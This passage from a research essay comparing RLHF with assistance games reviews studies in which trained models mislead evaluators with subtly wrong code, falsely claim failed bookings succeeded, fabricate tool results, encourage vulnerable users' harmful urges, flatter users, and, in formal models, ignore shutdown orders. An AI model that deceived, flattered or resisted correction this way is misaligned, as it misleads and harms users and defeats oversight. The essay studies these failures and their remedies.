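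Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the drop in accuracy. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but nine out of ten still became less accurate. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the programmers relied more on running tests. These programs could pass all three to five tests a programmer wrote, though the model had never seen them. In one case, such a program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its mistake was easy to find.

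On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, so evaluators could tell something was wrong.

### The same training with a correct reward

The most useful result for the dispute over RLHF comes from an appendix, in which Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a correct reward. The model now earned a reward on the reading task only if its answer was right, and on the programming task only if its code passed every test (an average of 34 per problem). People then judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

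This time the outputs became more correct. Evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell, and their rate of accepting wrong outputs rose much less than under the flawed rewards. The programmers' confidence also predicted more accurately whether the code worked.

This is close to a fair test because it changes the feedback and leaves the formalism alone. Both programming models were trained to maximize a fixed score, with no allowance for the score being wrong. The model scored on two easy tests learned to write code that fooled people, while the model scored on all the tests mostly learned to write better code. This is strong evidence that the failures come from the feedback, although the flawed feedback here imitated what people do and did not come from their actual verdicts.

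The reading result is harder to interpret. The correct reward did not depend on the model's argument, so it did not train the model to argue persuasively. The model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A reward for both correct answers and good explanations might have had a different effect.

### A problem with the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. The reward model never received the passage, so it could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. The policy received so little of the passage that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable, by GPT-4o's assessment. In their reproduction, the trained model picked the same letter about 98 percent of the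 time.

They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

It isn't clear which change made the hacking disappear. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the reasoning but took the full passage away again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but there was still no reward hacking. So the missing passage explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but something else about the original setup seems to have contributed to the model learning to mislead. The researchers also didn't repeat the study with people, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining mistakes would be.

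The original researchers said they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators have no time to check long texts. That fairly describes many evaluators, but a developer who can show the reward model the passage would normally do so. I therefore put little weight on the reading results as evidence about ordinary RLHF.

The programming results hold up better. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, but they found that training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. If the model trained on the correct reward had the same limits, those limits can't easily explain why it misled people so much less.

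### Learning which users to mislead

Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, whereas a model usually has little information about a paid evaluator. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of training a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 and used other language models to play the users.

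In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it acted as if it had never tried to book, or it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

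In another setting, users told the assistant about a harmful urge, such as a wish to take drugs again. Some users, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the assistant, gave high ratings when it encouraged them to act on the urge. The others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

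The other 98 percent of users offer little protection if the assistant can tell users apart. Suppose vulnerable users give encouragement 1 point more than good advice, and everyone else gives it 1 point less. On average, an assistant loses 0.96 points by encouraging everyone but gains 0.02 points by encouraging only the vulnerable users. Better feedback from the majority doesn't remove that gain.

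Feedback failed for different reasons in the two settings. The booking users couldn't see the error, so showing it to them would have removed the reward for lying. The vulnerable users saw everything the assistant wrote and approved of it anyway. This is an extreme form of sycophancy, and telling them more about the assistant's actions wouldn't fix it.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent these behaviors, with mixed success. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to protect vulnerable users, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying in the booking setting, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

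The study's main weakness is that no real users took part. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the study shows how training responds to such feedback, but not how common that feedback is. Still, the following year's GPT-4o update, which also used thumbs-up ratings, suggests the concern was reasonable.

### Deception in more recent models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared models before and after RLHF, suggests that the problem did not end with these older models. RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. It also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). On political questions, the increases were between about 4 and 10 percent.

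*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured deception in nine recent models working as agents, using 1,532 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version gave routine instructions and the other added pressure, a reward, conflicting goals or an opportunity to deceive, such as a system that checks whether files are attached but not what is in them. The table gives deception rates for five of the models on both versions.

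| Model | Using tools and reporting results | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 5% → 27% | 2% → 11% | 33% → 94% |

Another model judged whether each agent had been deceptive, and it agreed with people's combined verdicts on 97 of 100 cases. The rates cover all four inducements together, so they don't isolate the effect of weak checking. With inducements, deception was less common in software tasks that could be checked by running code than in medicine, law and finance, as we would expect if deception depends on what evaluators can verify. Claude Opus 5 departed from the wider pattern by deceiving more often when coding than when reporting tool results.

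*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found similar behavior in 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents guessed results, fabricated files and switched to other sources without saying so. Changing the instructions reduced this only a little.

Some of this behavior may have a more innocent explanation. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that in 10 to 25 percent of tool failures, agents stated a value the tool had never returned or invented a reason for withholding one. This depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signaled the failure, and agents that were told about it reported it honestly. An agent that has to infer a failure may, like Lang and colleagues' evaluator, be guessing what happened from an incomplete record.

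That can't be the whole explanation, because the broken tools in *DecepEval* returned explicit error messages. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely misreported its results under routine instructions, which fits the innocent explanation, but it did so in more than a third of the tool-use tasks when given an inducement.

These tests measure what models do without tracing it to a stage of training. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 come closer to doing so. When they studied broken promises, they found that training made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed its grader rewarded. They found the same pattern in a second task, where the model could falsify a log.

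### Letting a monitor see everything

In all of these cases, the incentive comes from maximization, but whether it does harm depends on the gap between what evaluators see and what is true. An assistant that maximizes approval has a reason to hide an error only if hiding it raises the score. If evaluators see and understand the error, the same maximization favors avoiding or admitting it. Critics of the formalism are right that strong maximization makes a small gap more dangerous, but in the software example, removing the evaluator's uncertainty about the log is enough to make honest logging optimal.

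A developer can narrow the gap without showing everything to the person who gives the ratings. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, add a monitor, a model that reads the full record of what the agent did and describes any deception it finds. A separate verifier checks whether the record supports the accusation. The agent then maximizes

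$$R_{\text{obs}}(o) - \lambda V,$$

where $R_{\text{obs}}(o)$ is the reward based on what the evaluator saw, $V$ is the verifier's score for the monitor's report, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The monitor earns $V$, so it gains by exposing real deception and loses by making false accusations or missing something.

In the software example, hiding errors looked worth 4.5 and honest logging 3.5. Half of the installations failed, so a penalty of more than 2 points for each hidden failure would make honest logging score higher. Li and colleagues prove more generally that the agent is honest in every equilibrium if the verifier is perfect, an honest policy can be truly optimal, and the expected penalty exceeds the advantage from fooling the evaluator. The result also holds if the verifier's mistakes are small enough and the penalty is still large enough.

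They tested the method on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On role-playing tasks, it reduced deception by 26 percent more than the best alternative, and it still helped when the monitor was weaker than the agent. They describe the method as a game, but it isn't an assistance game, because the monitor and the agent have opposing goals and the agent doesn't learn what the user wants. The agent still maximizes a score, though the score now reflects more of what happened.

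A monitor like this helps when the record contains evidence that the evaluator didn't see, but it may not help when the work itself is hard to judge. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could read all the code and run it as often as they liked within ten minutes, but they still accepted almost half of the wrong programs that the model wrote after RLHF.

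## Whether assistance games escape the limits of human feedback

An assistance game would not have made the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study better at finding bugs. The assistant could only have given their approval less weight, using a human model that includes how often they miss bugs. So assistance games escape the limits of human feedback only to the extent that a human model can correct for those limits.

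### What a correct human model can't recover

Lang and colleagues also studied a learner that, unlike ordinary RLHF, accounts for what evaluators can't see. It has an exact model of what the evaluator believes when she sees each possible log, and unlimited comparisons from her.

These comparisons reveal how good each log looks to her, which is the average return over everything she thinks might have produced it. If the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ contains her beliefs and $G$ is the true return, then $\mathbf{B}G$ lists these averages. Lang and colleagues prove that another return function $\tilde G$ predicts exactly the same choices if and only if

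$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad \mathbf{B}G' = 0,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a change in returns that some reward function could produce. The constant makes no difference to which behavior is best. $G'$ can make a difference, because it covers every way of raising some returns and lowering others that leaves all of her averages the same. If zero is the only such change, her comparisons determine the true return up to a constant.

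In the software example, the log of a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely and values the log at 11. That is consistent with the truth, that success is worth 11 either way, but also with a user who values success at 1 with error messages on and at 21 with them suppressed. If the installation succeeds half the time, leaving error messages on is the better choice, but under the wrong values its expected value is −1.5, compared with 8 for suppressing them. More comparisons can't correct the mistake, because both sets of values predict the same choices.

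Lang and colleagues tested such a learner on simulated evaluators in four cases, all of which ordinary RLHF got wrong. The learner, which knew the evaluator's beliefs, chose the best action in three, including both cases in the NumPy example, where the comparisons determine the return. In the CUDA example, where they don't, the learner hid errors in one case, as ordinary RLHF did. In the other, it correctly stopped after installing the drivers, which Lang and colleagues attributed to luck.

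This learner still maximized a single reward. In an assistance game, the assistant would average over all the rewards that fit. If it considered values of 1 and 21 for the two kinds of success as likely as 21 and 1, each kind would be worth 11 on average, and it would log errors honestly. This honesty would come from its prior, though, because the evaluator's choices don't rule out the wrong values. The assistant could also ask her whether she minds suppressed error messages, which is a better solution if she can answer.

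Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, as long as the exact beliefs would be enough to determine it. They also give an example in which a learner given the evaluator's exact beliefs could choose a reward that fits every comparison but leads to worse behavior than ordinary RLHF.

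### Telling goals from mistakes

Lang and colleagues gave their learner a model of the human. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a system could infer people's goals and their irrationality together from their behavior alone.

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Bob can beat her only if he has both remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and is going by the odds. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her goals in these two cases are exact opposites, but she makes the same move.

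It might help to watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she then acts sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some assumption of this kind is always necessary. Even if a system knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, her behavior is consistent with all of these accounts:

- she has the goals and weaknesses we would ordinarily attribute to her;
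- she has the opposite goals and gets everything backwards;
- she has no goals and would act this way regardless;
- she is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does.

Scientists often choose between explanations by favoring the simplest one, but this doesn't help here. Given a description of her behavior, the strange accounts take very little to add. A realistic account needs many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. (Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that realistic accounts are complex, and don't prove it.)

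The same problem arises with sycophancy. Evaluators who prefer agreeable replies may be making a mistake, or they may want assistants to be agreeable. The earlier calculation about muscle and fat subtracted the bonus for agreeing with the user on the reasonable assumption that the bonus was a mistake, but nothing in the verdicts showed that it was.

People infer each other's goals all the time, so the problem can't be hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and the mistakes they make, and that an AI system would need similar assumptions. Language models may have picked up many of these from human writing. But a developer could also use these assumptions to interpret feedback in RLHF, so they give assistance games no advantage.

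### When the human model is wrong

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how an assistant can help someone who is still finding out what she likes. Its game works like four slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated person asks for a machine and a robot decides which one to play. The person sees whether it pays out, but the robot sees only her requests.

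The researchers trained some robots with the correct model of how the person learns. They trained another on the assumption that she already knows the best machine and occasionally makes a random mistake, much as RLHF assumes that evaluators know what they want. The table shows how much each robot changed the total payout compared with having no robot.

| How the simulated person chooses | Correct human model | Assumes she already knows |
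|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the machine with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks machines in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors machines that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot had the wrong model of the person, its help was worse than no help for every learner except one. The robot treats the person's early experiments as settled preferences and keeps playing the machines she happened to try. She then has little chance to learn that another machine is better, so she keeps asking for the same ones. Chan and colleagues prove that this can leave the pair stuck on the wrong machine forever.

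But the human model doesn't have to be exact. A robot trained with the person in the first row also helped the next three kinds of learner, though less than a robot with the correct model did. As in Minecraft, where the most convenient human models produced the worst assistants, getting the general kind of mistake right seems to matter most. These were simulations of a very simple game, so they don't show how often real assistants would do harm.

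Training can also exploit the mistakes in a human model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to ask clarifying questions during simulated customer-service tasks. They rewarded each question by how much the user's answer raised the model's probability for her true goal. For example, asking how she wanted to pay for an exchange earned 0.65, because her answer mentioned a gift card, which was information the model needed. Asking her to confirm something she had already said earned −0.05.

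This reward didn't depend on anyone's approval, but the model still learned to exploit it. The simulated user revealed the next part of its goal even when asked a vague question, such as whether it had any additional information, so the model soon asked almost only vague questions. Deng and colleagues fixed this by training with a stricter simulated user that answers such questions with something like "No, that's all." The resulting model raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6 to 27.3 percent.

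The study used only part of an assistance game, because the trained model asked questions while another model did the task. But it had a hidden goal, a simulated human and a reward based on the true goal, the features that are supposed to prevent reward hacking. The score correctly measured how much the model had learned about the goal. The mistake was in the simulated human, so reward hacking in an assistance game can exploit the human model instead of the reward model.

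### When the reward function is wrong

An assistant that is uncertain about $\theta$ can still be certain of something false, because its uncertainty covers only the possibilities its designers included. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage a single programming error can do in this way.

In his example, $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The assistant can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, which would make the assistant value the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$. If $\theta = 1$, the risky action is worth −50, but the faulty assistant values it at 54.

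The error and $\theta = 1$ occur together 5 percent of the time, which lowers the average value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95 percent of cases can add at most 1.9. The person therefore loses on average whatever she tells the assistant to do. Teaching it the value of $\theta$ doesn't help, because learning that $\theta = 1$ makes a faulty assistant even more confident in the risky action.

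A shutdown button doesn't help either if the assistant is free to ignore it. An assistant that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to obey when she tells it to stop, because the order is evidence that it was about to do something bad. The faulty assistant lacks this reason because it has no uncertainty that the order could reduce. Carey finds that forcing the assistant to obey shutdown orders, whatever it calculates, raises the average value to 0.9, but only if the assistant can't avoid the button.

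Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem, so it doesn't depend on a sign error, which may seem contrived. The assistance game's argument for obedience is least reliable when something has gone wrong with the system, which is when people most need a shutdown button.

### Why a perfect assistant might withhold information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant with the right goal and the right human model may still not tell people as much as it can.

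Emmons and colleagues start with a case that favors assistance games. An assistant is about to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. A person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, whereas RLHF gave Lang and colleagues' assistant an incentive to hide errors. More generally, Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing the person doesn't, the two always have a best joint strategy in which the assistant withholds nothing.

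An assistant with private knowledge may withhold some information to communicate something more important. Suppose a person picks a version of CUDA from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, it should remove the incompatible versions from the list so that she picks one that works.

The assistant may also interfere with what she sees to learn her preferences. In another example, she chooses between two computers, both designed for ordinary processing, while the assistant needs to know whether she prefers machines with graphics processors. It can make one look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. She loses a little if she ends up with the less suitable computer, but what the assistant learns can help it make a more important choice for her later.

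Finally, less information can help people who make mistakes. Suppose someone is choosing between two settings for a command. The better setting is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the other is worth 0. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. If she chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1$, she does slightly better with the summary:

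$$4 \times 0.982 \approx 3.93 \qquad\text{against}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(1 \times 0.731) + \tfrac{1}{2}(7 \times 0.999) \approx 3.86.$$

The manual sometimes tells her that the difference is small, and then she is more likely to choose carelessly.

Emmons and colleagues call all this interference instead of deception. They prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Interference leaves her less certain but doesn't give her systematically false beliefs. For example, if she knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one.

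But real users rarely know an assistant's policy. Someone who took the fake graphics machine at face value would believe something false, and most people would call that deception. Emmons and colleagues show that if both sides can communicate freely and understand each other, an assistant doesn't need to interfere to share what it knows or to learn preferences. These proofs don't cover people who make random errors in their choices, and real messages take time and can be misunderstood.

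### Whether a trained network would play the game properly

Rohin Shah's argument for merging learning and acting is one of the best for assistance games, but he doubts that they will work for AI built by scaling up deep learning. Training searches for a network that performs well, and that network then computes what to do. For an assistance game to make it safe, the network would have to stay uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. But training only constrains how the network behaves on the training examples. Many networks behave the same way on those examples, and only some of them reason like the game's solution.

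One reply is that networks do seem to learn the right kind of behavior. In one version of Chan and colleagues' game, the robot could either play a machine itself or let the person choose. The trained network first tried all the machines so that the person could learn about them, then observed her choices, and finally played the machine it estimated to be best, though nobody had programmed these phases. Emmons and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Woodward and others, in which networks trained on an assistance game developed ways to seek and share information and to answer questions.

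This is encouraging, but Shah already grants that networks can behave well in training. He is concerned about new situations, where the evidence is less reassuring. Chan and colleagues tested the robot trained with the nearly optimal learner on six kinds of people, and it lowered the payout for five of them. An ideal reasoner with the same wrong assumption about people might also have failed, so this result doesn't prove that the network reasoned badly.

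Developers can also build some of the reasoning into the system. AssistanceZero, for example, makes separate predictions of the blueprint, so a researcher can check whether it is uncertain when it should be. But after training, a learned network can choose its actions without search, and nothing guarantees that it uses its uncertainty properly in an unfamiliar situation.

The best reply is probably that Shah's objection applies equally to RLHF. Nobody can guarantee how a network trained with RLHF reasons either, and Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 show that reinforcement learning can make a model focus on its grader. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer RLHF, but it means that what is proved about the game's solution need not be true of a network trained to play it.

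### The ten fundamental problems

An assistance game that developers could actually train would probably reduce six of the ten problems that Casper and colleagues consider fundamental to RLHF, but it would eliminate none of the ten.

| Problem | In an assistance game |
|---|---|
| People judge hard tasks badly | Shrinks |
| People can be misled | Shrinks |
| Good feedback is expensive | Remains |
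| Richer feedback takes more effort | Shrinks |
| A reward function describes one person's values poorly | Remains |
| One reward function can't represent a diverse society | Remains |
| Learned rewards generalize wrongly | Shrinks |
| Optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Shrinks |
| Policies misbehave in new situations | Remains |
| Capable agents seek power | Shrinks |

Assistance games reduce the difficulty of judging hard tasks because people can often convey a goal more easily than they can check the result. A patient can say that she wants to walk without pain, even if she can't evaluate a plan for surgery. But someone still has to determine during training whether the plan would work. No experiment has tested this advantage on work that people can't check, since results in Minecraft could be checked against the blueprint.

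People would also be somewhat harder to mislead, since the assistant would no longer gain from approval itself. It could still gain from weaknesses in the human model, as happened with Deng and colleagues' vague questions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it could even gain by changing what someone wants. Suppose serving a person's present preferences is worth 10, and the assistant could make her crave something very easy to provide. If the assistant thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the craving would count as her true preference, and satisfying it would then be worth 2,000, manipulating her is worth 20 on average.

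Good feedback would still be expensive, but more of the money would go to modeling people and less to rating replies. A few recorded sessions were enough for house building in Minecraft, but conversations are much more varied, and Suh and colleagues' results suggest that simulated users have to learn from real ones.

Assistance games should make the trade-off between rich and easy feedback less severe. An assistant can learn from ordinary behavior, which takes people no extra effort, and save its questions for when the answers matter. Training reduced the questions Deng and colleagues' model asked from 4.2 to 1.3 per task, while the success rate of the agent it was helping rose from 14.9 to 17.8 percent. But detailed answers still take more effort than choosing between two replies, and Lang and colleagues' theorem shows how much such choices can leave out.

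Like RLHF, an assistance game represents a person's values with a reward function, so both have difficulty when no reward function describes those values well. Chan and colleagues extended the game to people who are learning what they want, and Ma and colleagues extended it to goals that change during a conversation, but each extension adds assumptions about people. If no available value of $\theta$ describes someone, the assistant will misrepresent her however long it observes her.

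An assistance game has only one human by definition, so it leaves the problem of a diverse society unsolved. Adding more people would force someone to decide how to weigh their conflicting goals.

Learned rewards can generalize wrongly in an assistance game too, because many rewards fit the same evidence. The mistakes should do less damage there, because the assistant can keep learning and, like the cautious robot in the lava example, take all of those rewards into account when it acts. This helps only if the assistant gives enough weight to the right reward.

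Reward hacking would not occur in the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it, because both players receive the true reward. But to train a chatbot, developers have to replace the human with a simulated user and the true reward with some way of scoring the result, and a policy can exploit either. Reward hacking still decreases, because people's approval is no longer the target and the assistant can learn more about the goal while it works.

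Misbehavior in new situations remains, because it is the problem behind Shah's objection.

The assistant seeks less power if its assumptions are correct. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that an assistant uncertain about the reward has a reason to let people correct it. Suppose it is considering an action with a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to someone and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If it waits for her decision, and she stops it only when the action would be harmful, the average is 6.

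If she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$. Once she is wrong more than 40 percent of the time, the assistant serves her better by ignoring her. Armstrong and Mindermann observe more generally that a robot that best served an irrational person would take control away from her. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistant in such a game obeys shutdown orders under certain conditions, including that it knows her preferences from what it has observed and that she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. Outside such conditions, it can often fail to obey.

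Carey therefore thinks developers should look for systems whose obedience depends on much less, such as one small, verified component working correctly. His own attempts show how hard this is. He tried rewarding the assistant for shutting down, but it then shut itself down even when working properly. When he made the reward for shutting down equal to what the assistant expected from continuing, it still avoided the shutdown button whenever avoiding it earned slightly more.

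## What happens when only the feedback or only the formalism is changed

Shapira and colleagues note that when a model becomes more sycophantic after preference training, it is often unclear whether the cause is the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or their interaction. To separate these causes, the table sorts training methods by whether they maximize a reward or use an assistance game, and by whether the training score depends on approval or on information the assistant can't distort through what it tells the user.

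| | Scored on approval | Scored on information the assistant can't distort |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | RLHF, direct preference optimization | Hindsight feedback, hidden tests, proof checkers |
| Assistance game | No experiment | The Minecraft assistant, a proposed recipe for language models |

Moving along a row changes only the feedback, and moving down a column changes only the formalism.

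### Showing evaluators what happened next

Wen and colleagues' comparison with a correct reward moved along the top row. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, made a similar move by changing when evaluators give their verdict. Someone who rates advice as soon as she gets it has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences her prediction. If $U(s)$ is the utility she will get when the true state of the world is $s$, her immediate and later ratings are roughly

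$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[U(s)].$$

Here $b$ is what she believes after the conversation, and $P_W$ is what a separate world model predicts. An assistant can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by making her too optimistic, but this can't change $P_W$ if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution and have three to choose from. The chatbot has a full table of their features, but the customer has to ask it about them. Her utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that doesn't meet her requirement. If she buys something suitable, her utility is the lowest suitable price divided by the price she paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 gives a utility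 of 0.67.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer and judged pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. Depending on the condition, it judged them either right after the customer's decision or after it was also shown a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the right resolution. The table shows the results for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO maximizes the score from a learned reward model, while direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model.

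| Training method | When the judge gave its verdict | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Collecting verdicts after the outcome instead of immediately raised utility by 0.89 with PPO and by 0.69 with DPO. Replacing PPO with DPO raised it by 0.20 when verdicts were immediate and made no difference when they came after the outcome. So the reward model and its optimizer made bad feedback more harmful, but the feedback itself had a much larger effect.

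The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate. Suppose a satisfied customer gives +1, a disappointed one gives −1, and someone who buys nothing gives 0. If the world model is wrong about a television's resolution with probability $e$, a false claim that leads to a purchase earns

$$e \times 1 + (1 - e) \times (-1) = 2e - 1$$

on average. Honesty earns 0, so lying scores worse as long as the world model is right more than half the time. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own model to simulate outcomes, PPO still reached a utility of 0.12.

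They also had 200 people use chatbots trained with DPO on either immediate or hindsight feedback. Right after their decisions, the two groups were about equally satisfied, rating the immediate-feedback chatbot 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight chatbot 3.69. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. With the immediate-feedback chatbot, 64 percent of people regretted their decision and average utility was −0.16, compared with 23 percent and 0.43 with the hindsight chatbot. A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the hindsight chatbot.

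The training had much less effect on sycophancy. One test measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, with lower scores being better. The original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training with immediate feedback and 0.667 after training with hindsight. The improvement with hindsight is small, but encouraging because the training involved only shopping, which is unrelated to the test.

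Feedback given in hindsight can also miss mistakes. In the study with people, participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing more, so a chatbot that wrongly told someone that no television suited her would not have been corrected. Williams and colleagues' assistant learned a similar behavior, steering users away from booking. A language model also made the training judgments in both conditions, so the experiment fairly tests the timing of feedback but doesn't measure how real evaluators' mistakes affect training.

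### Replacing human comparisons with model judges

Developers can also keep reward maximization and replace the human evaluators. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares replies using written principles, and its choices are used to train the reward model. Researchers call the general approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The language model doesn't get tired, and developers can instruct it to ignore flattery.

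Since the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI has reported significant advances in minimizing sycophancy in its *GPT-5* system card. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the card's scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). The post welcomes the change but warns that training against obvious flattery could teach a model to flatter less noticeably. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so we can't tell from the scores how much any change in feedback contributed.

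Researchers can examine the open model OLMo 3 more closely because its developers published its training data and intermediate versions. Its DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs of replies. For roughly half of them, a fixed rule marked the reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the reply from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest. If sycophancy came mainly from human evaluators who like agreement, this stage should have added little sycophancy.

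In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12 percent of the time before the DPO stage and 32 percent afterwards.

The preferred replies don't look sycophantic. Only 11 of the pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and the assistant doesn't give in to the user in any of them. When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was the preferred one only 10.6 percent of the time. By Shapira and colleagues' measure, these labels should have made the model less sycophantic.

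Blank and colleagues trace the increase to the models that wrote the replies. Qwen3-32B backs down 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. If one model writes every preferred reply and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(x) = \ln \frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(x)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(x)},$$

where the two probabilities describe how likely each model is to write the reply. This reward favors everything Qwen3-32B is more likely to do, including things that never appear in the data. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates of backing down explained 76 percent of the variation in how often the trained model did so.

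Reversing the labels in the rule-based half of the data, so that the small model's replies won, produced a model that backed down only 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the original labels. This experiment changed the feedback and kept everything else. The preference labels clearly determined whether the model became more or less sycophantic, although no human evaluator had to like flattery for it to happen. (Reversing the labels isn't a practical remedy, because it also teaches the model to prefer worse replies.)

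The GPT-4.1 verdicts had a smaller effect, and training on them alone produced less than half of the full increase. Blank and colleagues suggest that a judge who picks the better reply tends to pick the more capable model's, and that more capable models tend to back down more. If so, a judge can spread sycophancy without preferring a sycophantic reply.

Removing a few bad examples is unlikely to fix sycophancy. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, but the model remained just as sycophantic. Neither view fully explains this kind of failure. The labels were mostly reasonable, but they contained almost no information about how to respond to a challenge, so the model's behavior there came from generalization.

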